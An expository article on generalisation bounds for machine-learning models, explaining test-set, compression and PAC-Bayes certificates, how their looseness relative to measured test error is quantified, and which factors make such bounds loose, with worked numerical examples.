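# Certified generalisation bounds and measured test error: how loose the bounds are and what the gap shows

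## Population loss, test loss and upper bounds

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is a computed upper limit on the loss that a trained machine-learning model will incur on new data. It holds at a stated confidence level, such as 95%, and under assumptions about where the data come from. Practitioners usually set aside some labelled data instead, train on the rest and measure the error on the data they set aside. Both results concern the model's unknown loss on new data, so they can be compared directly. For neural networks, the bound has often been far above the measured error. The size of the gap varies greatly with the kind of bound, and researchers disagree about what a large gap shows.

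### Three losses and a gap

For example, an image classifier might be a neural network that sorts photographs into ten equally common classes. Its developers train it on 50,000 labelled photographs and hold back another 10,000. A loss function scores how bad each prediction is. The simplest gives 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. In this example, the finished network mislabels 1% of the training photographs and 6% of the held-out ones.

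The training loss is the average loss on the data used for training, here 1%. The test loss is the average loss on held-out data that played no part in training or in any choice between models, here 6%. The developers want to know the population loss, which is the average loss of this one network, with its weights frozen, over the whole distribution of photographs. Nobody can observe it, because nobody has the whole distribution. The generalisation gap is population loss minus training loss, and the developers can estimate it as test loss minus training loss, here five percentage points. Names vary between papers. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, calls the population loss the risk, while *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) uses "generalization error" for the size of the gap.

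A classifier can have a small generalisation gap and still perform badly. If a tenth of photographs show cats, a network that labels every photograph "cat" gets about 90% wrong on any large sample, so its gap is close to zero. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that choosing from a small set of models prevents overfitting but may leave the training loss high. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) split the population loss into irreducible error (randomness in the data that no model could predict), an approximation gap (the rest of the training loss) and the generalisation gap. Most bounds add a computed allowance for the generalisation gap to the measured training loss.

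Training loss tends to underestimate the population loss because training picked the network that does well on the training photographs. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains this bias by considering what happens when one photograph is replaced with a fresh one from the same source. Replacing a held-out photograph doesn't change the network, so on average the test loss stays the same. The test loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the population loss. If a training photograph is replaced, training may return a different network, so the training photographs are no longer interchangeable with new ones.

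In Seldin's extreme case, a learner predicts from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or odd day. There are 2n students and a sample of size n. The learner may pick any mapping from IDs to answers, so it can always find one with zero training loss. But at least half the students are missing from the sample, and the learner can only guess their answers, so its population loss is at least 1/4.

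Even a test set gives a biased score when it is used to choose between networks. For example, if the developers dislike the 6%, train a different network, score it on the same 10,000 photographs and keep whichever scores better, that network's score is biased.

### A bound for one fixed model

An unbiased estimate can still be off, since the 10,000 held-out photographs may happen to be easy ones. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much luck is plausible. For m independent losses between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of the true mean by more than s is at most exp(−2ms²). (Alquier's proof exponentiates the shortfall, bounds the average of the result and applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be many times its own mean.) Setting exp(−2ms²) equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for s gives the basic test-set bound.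 With probability at least 1 − δ,

population loss ≤ test loss + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

With 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.2 points, so the developers can certify an error of at most 7.2%. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the term only to 1.5 points. Halving the term takes four times as many photographs. The number of weights does not appear in the formula.

The probability refers to the draw of the held-out photographs, because the frozen network's population loss is fixed and only the test loss varies from draw to draw. At most about 5% of possible held-out sets would give an upper bound below the population loss, and those sets cannot be identified from the data. The guarantee also requires the held-out examples to be independent and to come from the same distribution as future ones. Seldin warns of the case where a language model is trained on *The Wall Street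 Journal* and then applied to Twitter.

### The compression bound

If the developers put the training loss into the same formula, with n = 50,000 training photographs, they get an upper bound of 1% plus about half a point, which the 6% test error contradicts. The bound fails because Hoeffding's inequality requires a model that does not depend on the sample, and this network was trained on those photographs.

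The solution is to make the guarantee hold at once for every model that training might have returned. Suppose there are M candidates, each allowed a failure probability of δ/M. The chance that the bound fails for at least one of them is then at most the sum of these probabilities, δ. This is the union bound, and it replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). Because the logarithm grows slowly, comparing 20 networks on the same 10,000 held-out photographs raises the added term only from 1.2 points to 1.7.

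The split of δ need not be equal. Seldin calls δ a "confidence budget" and divides it unevenly, and description lengths offer a natural way to do this. Each possible network gets a binary description in a prefix-free code, in which no description is the opening of another, so a decoder always knows where one ends. A network whose description takes c bits gets the share δ × 2^(−c). For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free code, and their shares are a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of δ, which add up to exactly δ. By Kraft's inequality, the shares in a prefix-free code never add up to more than δ. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes this inequality as the starting point for linking codes to probabilities.

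Now apply the fixed-model bound to each network with its own share in place of δ. Since ln(1/(δ × 2^(−c))) = c ln 2 + ln(1/δ), the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all networks simultaneously,

population loss ≤ training loss + √( (c ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives the bound in this form, with c based on the length of the shortest program that produces the model. Nobody can compute that length, but any compressed file of the model gives an upper limit on it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses C ln 2 for a file of C bits and adds 2 ln C for making the description self-delimiting. At 10,000 bits, the first term is about 6,900 and the second about 18.

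If the image classifier has a million weights stored at 32 bits each, the added term is about 15, or 1,500 percentage points. Compressing the network to 10,000 bits would reduce the term to 26 points. To certify a loss of 6% from a training loss of 1%, the developers would need to describe the network in about 356 bits, roughly 45 bytes, without losing any training accuracy. The bound is rightly large for Seldin's birthday learner. An arbitrary mapping takes one bit per student, or 2n bits in all, so the added term is at least √(ln 2), or 0.83.

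The developers must fix the code before they see the training data. Otherwise they could assign the codeword 0 to whatever network training returned and describe it in a single bit. Any code fixed in advance is allowed, so "simple" means only "short in the chosen code". Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18. One family contains all the straight lines, another contains the cubics that begin x³ − 4x², and each has 361 members. A bound that counts members does not distinguish between the two families. The bound is low only if the family or code chosen in advance happens to suit the data.

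### The PAC-Bayes bound

A list of codewords suits a countable set of models, but theory usually treats network weights as continuous. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") handle continuous weights by bounding the loss of a distribution over models. They go back to work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson and by McAllester in the late 1990s. The bound applies to a randomised version of the image classifier, which draws a fresh set of weights for each photograph, for example from normal distributions centred on the trained values, and labels the photograph with the resulting network.

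The prior, π, is a distribution over weights that the developers fix without using the training data. The posterior, ρ, is the distribution they end up with, and it may depend on the data in any way. Despite the names, neither has to come from Bayesian inference; in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) the prior is an "analytical device" that the learning algorithm may or may not use. In the form that Seldin recommends for intuition, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors simultaneously,

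average population loss under ρ ≤ average training loss under ρ + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average, over models drawn from ρ, of the logarithm of how much more probable ρ makes that model than π did. It is also the average extra length needed to describe draws from ρ in a code designed for π instead of one designed for ρ. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives the example of a fair die and a die that shows only even numbers. If the fair die is the prior and the even die the posterior, the divergence is ln 2, or one bit. If they are swapped, the divergence is infinite, because a code designed for the even die may have no word for a 3. So a posterior can narrow down what the prior allowed, which increases the divergence, but it cannot put weight on models that the prior excluded without making the divergence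 infinite.

The fixed-model and compression bounds are special cases of the PAC-Bayes bound. If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero and the result is the fixed-model bound, apart from the small ln(2√n) term. If the posterior puts everything on one network from a countable list, the divergence is c ln 2 and the result is the compression bound. For posteriors between these extremes, Seldin rewrites the divergence as the average description length minus the posterior's entropy (its spread), so spreading the posterior over many networks that fit equally well lowers the divergence. This complexity term depends on the posterior chosen after training, whereas a uniform-convergence bound fixes one term in advance for a whole set of models.

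With continuous weights, a posterior concentrated on a single point has infinite divergence from the prior. The certificate therefore covers the randomised classifier but not the network at its centre, which is a limitation for anyone who wants to deploy that one network. Lotfi and colleagues note that compression bounds do apply to a single deterministic network.

The square-root bound above simplifies Seeger's classical theorem, which limits a divergence between the training loss and the population loss. The theorem's bound is the largest population loss within that limit, found numerically. It is tighter than the square-root form, especially when the training loss is small. With a training loss of 1% and a divergence between posterior and prior equivalent to 10,000 bits, the square-root form certifies 27% for the image classifier and Seeger's form certifies about 16%.

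### When a bound is vacuous

A bound is vacuous when it is no better than a value that holds trivially. Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so an upper bound of 1,500% is vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues use a stricter standard, the error of random guessing, which is 1 − 1/V for V possible answers, or 90% with ten classes. By that standard, a bound of 95% for the image classifier is valid but vacuous.

The formulas above assume a loss between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer, so it can be arbitrarily large when that probability is close to zero. Uniform guessing over ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) or 3.3 bits. A bound above this value is usually considered vacuous, even though the loss itself can be higher.

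Lotfi and colleagues get round this by smoothing, which mixes the network's probabilities with a small share α of uniform guessing. For V classes, the loss is then at most ln(V/α), and the square-root term is multiplied by that maximum. With ten classes and α at 1%, the maximum is 6.9 nats, so a 10,000-bit description adds about 1.8 nats to the loss bound, compared with the 26 points it added to the error bound. The resulting bound applies to the smoothed classifier.

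A bound only has to beat random guessing to be non-vacuous, which is a weak requirement, particularly when there are many possible answers. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), where uniform guessing has a loss of about 11 nats per token and the training loss is about 2.

### The model in hand and the average model

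Alquier calls the result of an empirical bound a "numerical certificate", a statement such as "the risk is at most 0.12, with probability at least 0.99". A bound gives a certificate only if every term on its right-hand side can be computed from the data. Oracle bounds, which compare a model with the best one in its set, contain unknown quantities and so do not give a certificate.

Other bounds hold only on average over training samples. If the developers repeated the entire procedure a thousand times, each time with 50,000 fresh photographs, a bound in expectation would limit the mean population loss of the thousand networks. Such a bound has no δ, and *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) classes it as the weaker kind of guarantee. A mean of 6% could come from losses of 3% in nine runs out of ten and 33% in the tenth. For the one network actually trained,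 a mean of 6% guarantees, by Markov's inequality, only that the loss is below 60% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Many information-theoretic bounds limit the average gap using the mutual information between the weights and the training set, which is roughly how much the weights reveal about the particular sample. Yang and colleagues point out that this quantity is hard to estimate for such high-dimensional weights. Stability arguments are based on how little the trained model's loss changes when one training example is replaced, and they exist in both averaged and high-probability versions.

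The PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability over the training sample, but it bounds an error averaged over the posterior. A "single-draw" bound covers one network drawn from that posterior, and according to *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) such bounds are the hardest to obtain. The test-set and compression bounds apply, with high probability, to the one network the developers hold, but the error they bound is still an average over photographs. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) makes that point about information-theoretic bounds. It also applies to a certificate of 7.2%, which doesn't show which photographs the network will mislabel.

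## How the gap between bound and test loss is measured

Researchers report the looseness of a certificate in several ways, and the same result can look fairly tight by one measure and very loose by another. In a hypothetical example, developers train a ten-class classifier on 60,000 examples and compress it into a file of 2,000 bits. The compressed network mislabels 2.0% of the training examples and 2.5% of 10,000 held-out examples. The developers want 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05.

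### One network, five measures

For the compression bound, 2,000 ln 2 is 1,386.3 and ln(1/0.05) is 3.0. Dividing their sum by 2 × 60,000 and taking the square root gives 0.1076, and adding the training error of 0.020 gives a certificate of 0.128. Nearly all of the added term comes from the description length, so raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% would raise the certificate by less than 0.0002. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives a bound of this kind by counting models instead of bits; a 2,000-bit file corresponds to a class of 2^2000 networks.

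The held-out examples give a second certificate, the test-set bound, which is 0.025 + √(3.0/20,000), or about 0.037.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bound-to-test ratio | 0.128 / 0.025 | 5.1 |
| Slack | 0.128 − 0.025 | 0.103 |
| Bounded gap over realised gap | 0.1076 / 0.005 | about 21 |
| Comparison with random guessing | 0.128 against 0.90 | non-vacuous |
| Comparison with a test-set bound | 0.128 against 0.037 | 3.4 times as high |

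Even the test-set bound has a bound-to-test ratio of about 1.5, because 10,000 examples leave some uncertainty about the population loss. A ratio of 1 is therefore an unrealistic target for a certificate computed from training data.

### What each measure leaves out

The bound-to-test ratio grows without limit as the test error approaches zero. Suppose the developers improve the network, keeping it at 2,000 bits, until it makes no mistakes on the training examples and ten on the held-out ones. The certificate improves from 0.128 to 0.108, but the ratio rises from 5.1 to 108. Even the test-set bound would then have a ratio of 13. With no held-out mistakes, both ratios would be infinite.

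Whether a ratio of bound to test loss is large also depends on the loss function. Random guessing among ten classes has a 90% error rate, 36 times the network's 2.5%, so a bound 5.1 times the network's error is still far better than guessing. In the language-model example of Finzi and colleagues, if the test loss is close to the training loss, the loss from guessing is only about 5.5 times the model's, so a bound with a ratio of 5.1 would guarantee little more than guessing does.

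Slack is the closest of these measures to the formal definition of tightness. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound tight when the difference between it and the population loss is small with high probability. Slack uses the test loss in place of the population loss, but it isn't scaled to the size of that loss. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, tabulate PAC-Bayes certificates from earlier experiments beside test scores. For a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the certificate was 1.55% and the test score 1.04%. For Bioresponse, a two-class dataset with 3,751 examples, they were 31.8% and 26.1%. The MNIST certificate is much tighter by slack (0.5 points against 5.7) but looser by ratio (1.49 against 1.22).

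Dividing the bound on the generalisation gap by the measured gap leaves the training loss out of the comparison. This is reasonable because the training loss is measured directly and the theorem only bounds the gap. However, the measured gap is a small difference between two measured losses, so it is noisy. *Theoretical Foundations of Latent Posterior Factors* (2026) reports an example with a network of about 2,800 parameters. As the training set grew from 2,002 to 3,003 to 4,200 examples, the bound on the gap fell from 0.278 to 0.253 to 0.228, but the ratio went from 31 to 41 to 27 because the measured gap happened to dip to 0.0062 at the middle size. The ratio would be negative if the test loss came out below the training loss, which can happen by chance.

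The same paper reports a "bound margin" of 96.3% for its largest run. This is one minus the ratio of the realised gap to the bounded gap, so a higher percentage means a looser bound. In this run, the bounded gap is 27 times the realised gap, and the certificate is 5.7 times the test loss.

Authors use different standards for calling a bound non-vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives a bound above 100% error as its example of a vacuous one, and *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) counts any error bound below 100% as non-vacuous. Gastpar and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which the bound must be lower than the error of random guessing. A 60% bound on a two-class problem is therefore non-vacuous by the 2021 standard but vacuous by theirs. Random guessing is a poor baseline when the classes are unequal. If one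 class made up 90% of the examples, always choosing it would give an error of 10%, which is lower than the developers' certificate of 12.8%.

For language models, a bound can easily meet the stricter standard of beating uniform guessing and still be loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a non-vacuous bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, against 15.62 bits for uniform guessing over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. That bound is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens. The bound for Gemma-2B, 13.60 bits against 17.97, is equivalent to guessing among about 12,000 tokens out of more than 250,000. Both are real guarantees, but a very bad model could also meet them. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, calling a bound "tight" if it is of the same order of magnitude as the best test error reported for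 the dataset. Read literally, this still allows the bound to be several times that error.

A test-set bound is the practical alternative to a training-set certificate, so comparing the two is probably the most informative check. The answer depends on the inequality behind each number, however. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, give two test-set bounds that are sharper than Hoeffding's:

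- The binomial-tail bound is the largest error rate at which a test set would still have a 5% chance of showing so few mistakes. For 250 mistakes in 10,000 it is 0.028.
- The Chernoff bound measures the divergence between the test error q and a candidate error rate p as q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). It is the largest p for which this divergence is at most ln(1/δ)/m, where m is the number of held-out examples. Here it gives 0.029.

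The developers could also use the Chernoff form for the compression bound, with 1,389.3 in place of ln(1/δ) and 60,000 in place of m. This would lower their certificate from 0.128 to 0.066 and the bound-to-test ratio from 5.1 to 2.6. About half of the original ratio therefore came from using Hoeffding's inequality rather than from the network or its description. Comparing two bounds is misleading if one uses a sharp inequality and the other uses Hoeffding's.

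The size of the held-out set also matters, because test-set bounds loosen when it is small. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues deleted 98% of Spambase, a small dataset, which left 92 examples, about nine of them for testing. The test-set bounds on the smallest datasets rose to between 0.7 and 0.8, while the PAC-Bayes certificate for Spambase stayed below 0.2. With plenty of data, test-set bounds are usually tighter than PAC-Bayes certificates. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split.

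### What a fair comparison requires

The certificate and the test loss must belong to the same model. A compression bound covers only the compressed network, which is often less accurate than the original. If the original network had a test error of 1.5%, the certificate of 12.8% would be 8.5 times that figure, but it would not bound the original network's error. The bound should be judged against the compressed network's test error of 2.5%. The 1.5% is useful for deciding whether the guarantee is worth the lost accuracy.

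PAC-Bayes certificates cover a randomised classifier, which causes the same difficulty. In the table by Picard-Weibel and colleagues, the test-set bound was lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate in 13 of 14 cases, at equal confidence. But the test-set bounds are for the single network at the centre of the prior, so the two columns certify different classifiers. The effect may be small, since Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the randomised classifier's test error stayed close to that of the network at the centre of the posterior. Their result is a measurement, however, and a guarantee for the central network needs an extra term, which Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère derive for smooth losses in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026).

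The bound and the test loss must also use the same loss function on the same scale. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train with a cross-entropy loss that they cap and rescale to lie between 0 and 1, and then certify the error rate. A certificate for the rescaled loss would have been easy to misread. If the cap corresponds to a probability of 0.0001, a rescaled loss of 1 means 9.2 nats, and uniform guessing over ten classes has a loss of 0.25. A bound of 0.3 would therefore be vacuous, even though it would look low.

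Some papers plot only the leading term of a bound. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the generalisation gap by a sum of three terms, but its experiments compare the measured gap with only the main one, Γ, which depends on the size of the loss gradients during training. One of the omitted terms, 3√(ln(4n/δ)/(2n)), is about 0.12 on a loss scale from 0 to 1, given the 4,000 training images and δ = 0.05. It stays constant during training, so omitting it does not change the shape of the curve. The other omitted term grows with training time, and in long runs it grows at a rate similar to the theorem's upper limit on Γ. The theorem gives only this term's growth rate, without constants. The theorem also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, whereas the experiments use the logistic loss, which has no upper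 limit. Γ may still track the gap well, but it is not a certified bound, so its distance from the measured gap does not show how loose the full bound is.

Every choice developers make by looking at the data needs a share of δ. Catoni's family of PAC-Bayes bounds has a free parameter, and each bound is valid for a value fixed in advance. Foong and colleagues call it "illegal" to pick the value that gives the lowest bound on the data unless a union bound covers the candidates. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried several splits of the data between building the prior and computing the certificate. They kept the split with the best certificate and mention no union bound.

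Accounting for such choices usually raises the bound only slightly. Four candidate divisions would add ln 4, about 1.4, to a numerator that already contains ln(2√n/δ), which is about 8 for 1,000 examples. In the invented example, trying eight levels of compression would raise the certificate by less than 0.0001. Without this correction, however, the stated confidence is unproven.

The bounds being compared should also have the same confidence level. A randomised classifier's training loss is an average over infinitely many networks and can't be computed exactly, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimate it from 150,000 sampled networks. They allow a failure probability of 0.01 for the sampling and 0.025 for the PAC-Bayes bound, then compute the test-set bounds with δ = 0.035, the sum of the two.

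The test loss needs a confidence interval, especially when the gap is small. In the invented example, a 95% interval for the population error runs from about 2.2% to 2.8%. The bound-to-test ratio could therefore be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.8, which hardly affects the conclusion. But the ratio of gaps could be anywhere from 13 to more than 50, so "about 21" is much less precise than it looks.

Reusing a test set to choose among networks makes the bound look looser than it is, because the chosen network's test error tends to be too low. Suppose the developers train 20 compressed networks, all with a true error of 2.5%, and report the one that scores best on the 10,000 held-out examples. If the networks' mistakes are independent, the winner's test error will be about 2.2% on average, by luck. The compression bound is still valid for the winner, because it holds for every network in the code at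 once. But the bound-to-test ratio rises from 5.1 to 5.8, and the ratio of gaps rises from about 21 to about 50. Networks trained on the same data share many mistakes, so the bias would be smaller in practice.

This affects the test-set bound more directly, because the bound no longer holds at the stated confidence unless the developers apply the union bound over all 20 networks. When a field has tuned its methods on one public test set for years, nobody knows how many candidates the union bound must cover.

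### Sound bounds and numerical estimates

A bound is sound if its guarantee follows from quantities that the developers have computed or safely overestimated. Many theorems contain a worst case that would take too much computation to find, and replacing it with a sampled estimate gives up soundness. For example, uniform stability is the largest change in loss on any test example when any one example in any training set is replaced. A researcher can retrain the network with a few replacements and record the largest change, but this can't exceed the true maximum and may be smaller. The resulting "bound" can therefore fall below the gap it is supposed to limit.

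*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) compares sound bounds with numerical ones of this kind and reports that one baseline "consistently violates soundness" on a synthetic dataset. A valid 95% certificate may fail for up to 5% of training samples, so occasional failures prove little, but a method that fails consistently does not provide that guarantee. The paper's own method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight at every training step, wide enough to include every value the weight could have taken if some training examples had been different. Because the limits are wider than necessary, any error makes the bound too high, never too low.

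Soundness makes the gap harder to interpret. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that a lower certificate may reflect a smaller overestimate by the verifier rather than a real improvement in generalisation. Likewise, a large ratio of bound to test loss may come mostly from the verifier. An unsound estimate can easily have a ratio closer to 1, but comparing the two ratios is unfair because only the sound bound had to cover the worst case.

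A sound bound can still be set against the wrong measurement. Information-theoretic bounds usually limit the expected (average) gap, as *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes, and so does the main theorem of Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker. Their appendix shows how much more a guarantee for one trained network can cost. Let γ be a certified limit on how far any loss can move when one training example is replaced, and let M be the certified range of the loss. The expected gap is then at most γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of the network actually trained satisfies

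realised gap ≤ γ (1 + √(2n ln(1/δ))) + M √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the multiplier on γ is about 600. If γ is 0.0001 and M is 1, the bound on the expected gap is 0.0001 and the bound on the realised gap is about 0.065. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker point out that sharper inequalities could reduce the difference. The smaller figure bounds an average, so the matching measurement is the mean gap over many fresh training sets, not the gap from a single training run. A benchmark with one fixed training set can provide many training sets only if that set is split into smaller ones.

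## Which parts of a bound make it loose

The running example, a 2,000-bit network with 2.0% training error and 2.5% test error, had a first certificate of 12.8%, which is 10.3 points above its test error. Part of that slack comes from the choice of inequality and can be removed without any trade-off. The rest depends on the length of the description, the confidence level, the kind of model the theorem covers and how many options the developers tried.

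### The concentration inequality

The description length c enters the bound through the per-example term K = (c ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n, which here is 1,389.3/60,000, or 0.0232 nats. Hoeffding's inequality gives a certificate p by solving 2(p − q)² = K, where q is the training error. The binary-KL form, which is the Chernoff test-set bound applied to training data, solves kl(q, p) = K instead, where kl is the binary KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, kl(q, p) is never smaller than 2(p − q)², so it reaches K at a lower or equal p. This is why the certificate falls from 0.128 to 0.066.

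The binary-KL form improves on the square-root form most at low error, where error counts fluctuate less. The variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an error rate of 50% but about 0.02 at 2%. The square-root form comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses 0.25 at every error rate. With K fixed at 0.0232, it therefore adds 10.8 percentage points to any training error. The binary-KL form adds 2.3 points to a training error of zero, 4.6 to one of 2%, 7.7 to one of 10% and 10.4 to one of 30%.

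The catch is that the binary-KL form has no closed formula for p. A computer finds it by search almost instantly, but authors who train a network to minimise its own certificate have usually wanted a formula they could differentiate. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, compare the common closed forms and add two of their own, the last two formulas below. On the running example they give:

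| Form | Formula | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | q + √(K/2) | 0.128 |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin | q + 2K + √(2qK) | 0.097 |
| Quadratic | (√(q + K/2) + √(K/2))² | 0.081 |
| Tighter refined Pinsker | the quadratic form with K(1 − q) in place of K | 0.080 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | q + K + √(2qK) | 0.074 |
| Binary KL | numerical search | 0.066 |

Among the closed-form bounds, the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is tightest when q and K are both small, and the square-root bound is tightest over the largest range of q and K.

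Catoni's family of bounds reaches the same 0.066 by another route. Each member has a parameter β, and the best value for the example is about 1.24. With β at 0.5 or 3 the certificate would be about 0.083 or 0.084. The best β depends on the training error and on K, so developers who pick it after training must pay for the choice. For a given training loss and divergence, Foong and colleagues prove that the best Catoni bound is as tight as anything the standard PAC-Bayes proof can deliver. A lower certificate for this network therefore needs a shorter description, more data or a new kind of proof. (An exact binomial calculation would save a few nats out of 1,389.)

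The usual PAC-Bayes version of the binary-KL bound also contains the term ln(2√n). At 60,000 examples this term is 6.2 nats and makes no visible difference to the bound. At 30 examples it is 2.4 nats, or 0.08 per example, which is more than three times the budget K in the running example.

### Description length and confidence

If the developers could halve the description to 1,000 bits without losing any training accuracy, the certificate would fall from 0.066 to 0.049. They would usually lose some accuracy, but the certificate would still be lower than 0.066 as long as the training error stayed below about 3.2%.

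The bound depends on bits per example, so a description length means little without the number of training examples. With the same 2,000 bits and the same training error, the certificate would be about 27% for 6,000 training examples and 3.1% for 600,000. A 20,000-bit network trained on 600,000 examples gets the same 6.6% as the original, so much larger files can be tolerable on large datasets. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues compressed a network for MNIST to 0.38 KB and one for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, to 46.3 KB. The ImageNet file is about 120 times as large but uses only about six times as many bits per example.

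Their method trains the weights only within a small random subspace, so the file stores a few hundred or thousand coordinates instead of every weight. Each coordinate takes one of a few learned values, and a variable-length code compresses these values. For instance, 800 coordinates with seven possible values, at an average of 2.2 bits each, take 1,760 bits. The table of values and their frequencies takes another 182, so the whole file is a little under 2,000 bits. The 2022 paper also tried standard pruning (deleting small weights) in place of the subspace step. This change in compression method increased the MNIST file from 0.4 to 6.5 KB and raised the certificate from 11.6% to 47.9%.

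PAC-Bayes bounds have a similar inefficiency. Researchers usually restrict the posterior to an independent normal distribution for each weight, which can make the divergence larger than necessary. To estimate how much this restriction loosens the bound, Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, sampled from the posterior that minimises the bound, estimated its divergence from the prior and compared the resulting bound with the usual one. On MNIST the difference was as much as 5–6% in some cases. Without some care to limit the divergence, the complexity term can dominate the bound. For a network of 100 units that can fit its training sample perfectly, Alquier calculates a bound on the error rate of 13.58, or 1,358%.

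The confidence level adds little by comparison. Moving δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds 3.9 nats to 1,389, or fewer than six bits. In a test-set bound, the confidence term accounts for the whole gap between the bound and the measured error. With 250 mistakes in 10,000, the same change in δ raises the Chernoff bound from 2.9% to 3.1%.

### Certifying a different model

Compressing a network raises its test error before any bound is applied, by one percentage point if the original network's test error was 1.5%. In their 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether one can infer anything about the original network from a bound on the compressed one.

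Randomising a network's weights can raise its test error. García-Pérez and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST with a prior that used no data. In their best first run, the randomised classifier had a test error of 16.3%, against 9.6% for the single network at the centre of the posterior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found little difference between the two errors, but they built their priors from part of the data, which probably allowed the posterior to have an accurate centre with little noise around it.

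Developers who want to deploy one fixed model then have to convert the bound on the random model into a bound on the fixed one. This step, called derandomisation, loosens the bound. The oldest method applies to majority votes and doubles the bound. If a weighted vote gets an example wrong, voters holding at least half the weight got it wrong, so a voter drawn at random according to the weights errs on that example at least half the time. The vote's error rate is therefore at most twice the random voter's.

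In *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, Leblanc and Germain (2025) show that the fixed classifier's error rate is exactly (G − b)/(a − b), where G is the random classifier's error rate, a is its error rate on the examples that the fixed classifier gets wrong, and b is its error rate on the rest. The factor of two is the worst case, with a = 1/2 and b = 0. But a is often larger than 1/2. If three voters have weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the lightest group with at least half the weight has 0.60, so a is at least 0.60 and the factor falls to 1.67. Leblanc and Germain compute this minimum weight with an algorithm for splitting a set of numbers as evenly as possible.

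The new method's bound was at least as tight as every rival bound on all 12 datasets tested, and often about half the next best. However, the method favours votes in which a few voters dominate, because those votes have no near-even splits. On MNIST, with 200 decision trees as voters, the factor-two method gave a certificate of 26.9% for a vote with a test error of 8.0%, while the new method gave 23.6% for a vote with a test error of 22.6%. The new method's certificate is only one percentage point above the test error, but few developers would choose to deploy that classifier. The new method does not always raise the test error. On the Pend dataset, it lowered the certificate from 12.0% to 8.9% and the test error from 2.5% to 1.4%.

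Another approach certifies a single network drawn once from the posterior, and includes the chance of an unlucky draw in the bound's failure probability. In experiments with 400 neural networks, *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) reports a tighter bound for the drawn network than for the randomised classifier. According to the paper, the randomised bound is looser because it needs an extra allowance for estimating an average loss from a limited number of sampled networks.

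For the network at the posterior's centre, Lemire Paquin and colleagues isolate the exact price. They define the Jensen gap as the central network's loss minus the average loss of the random networks. With high probability,

population loss of central network ≤ its training loss + (population Jensen gap − training Jensen gap) + PAC-Bayes complexity term

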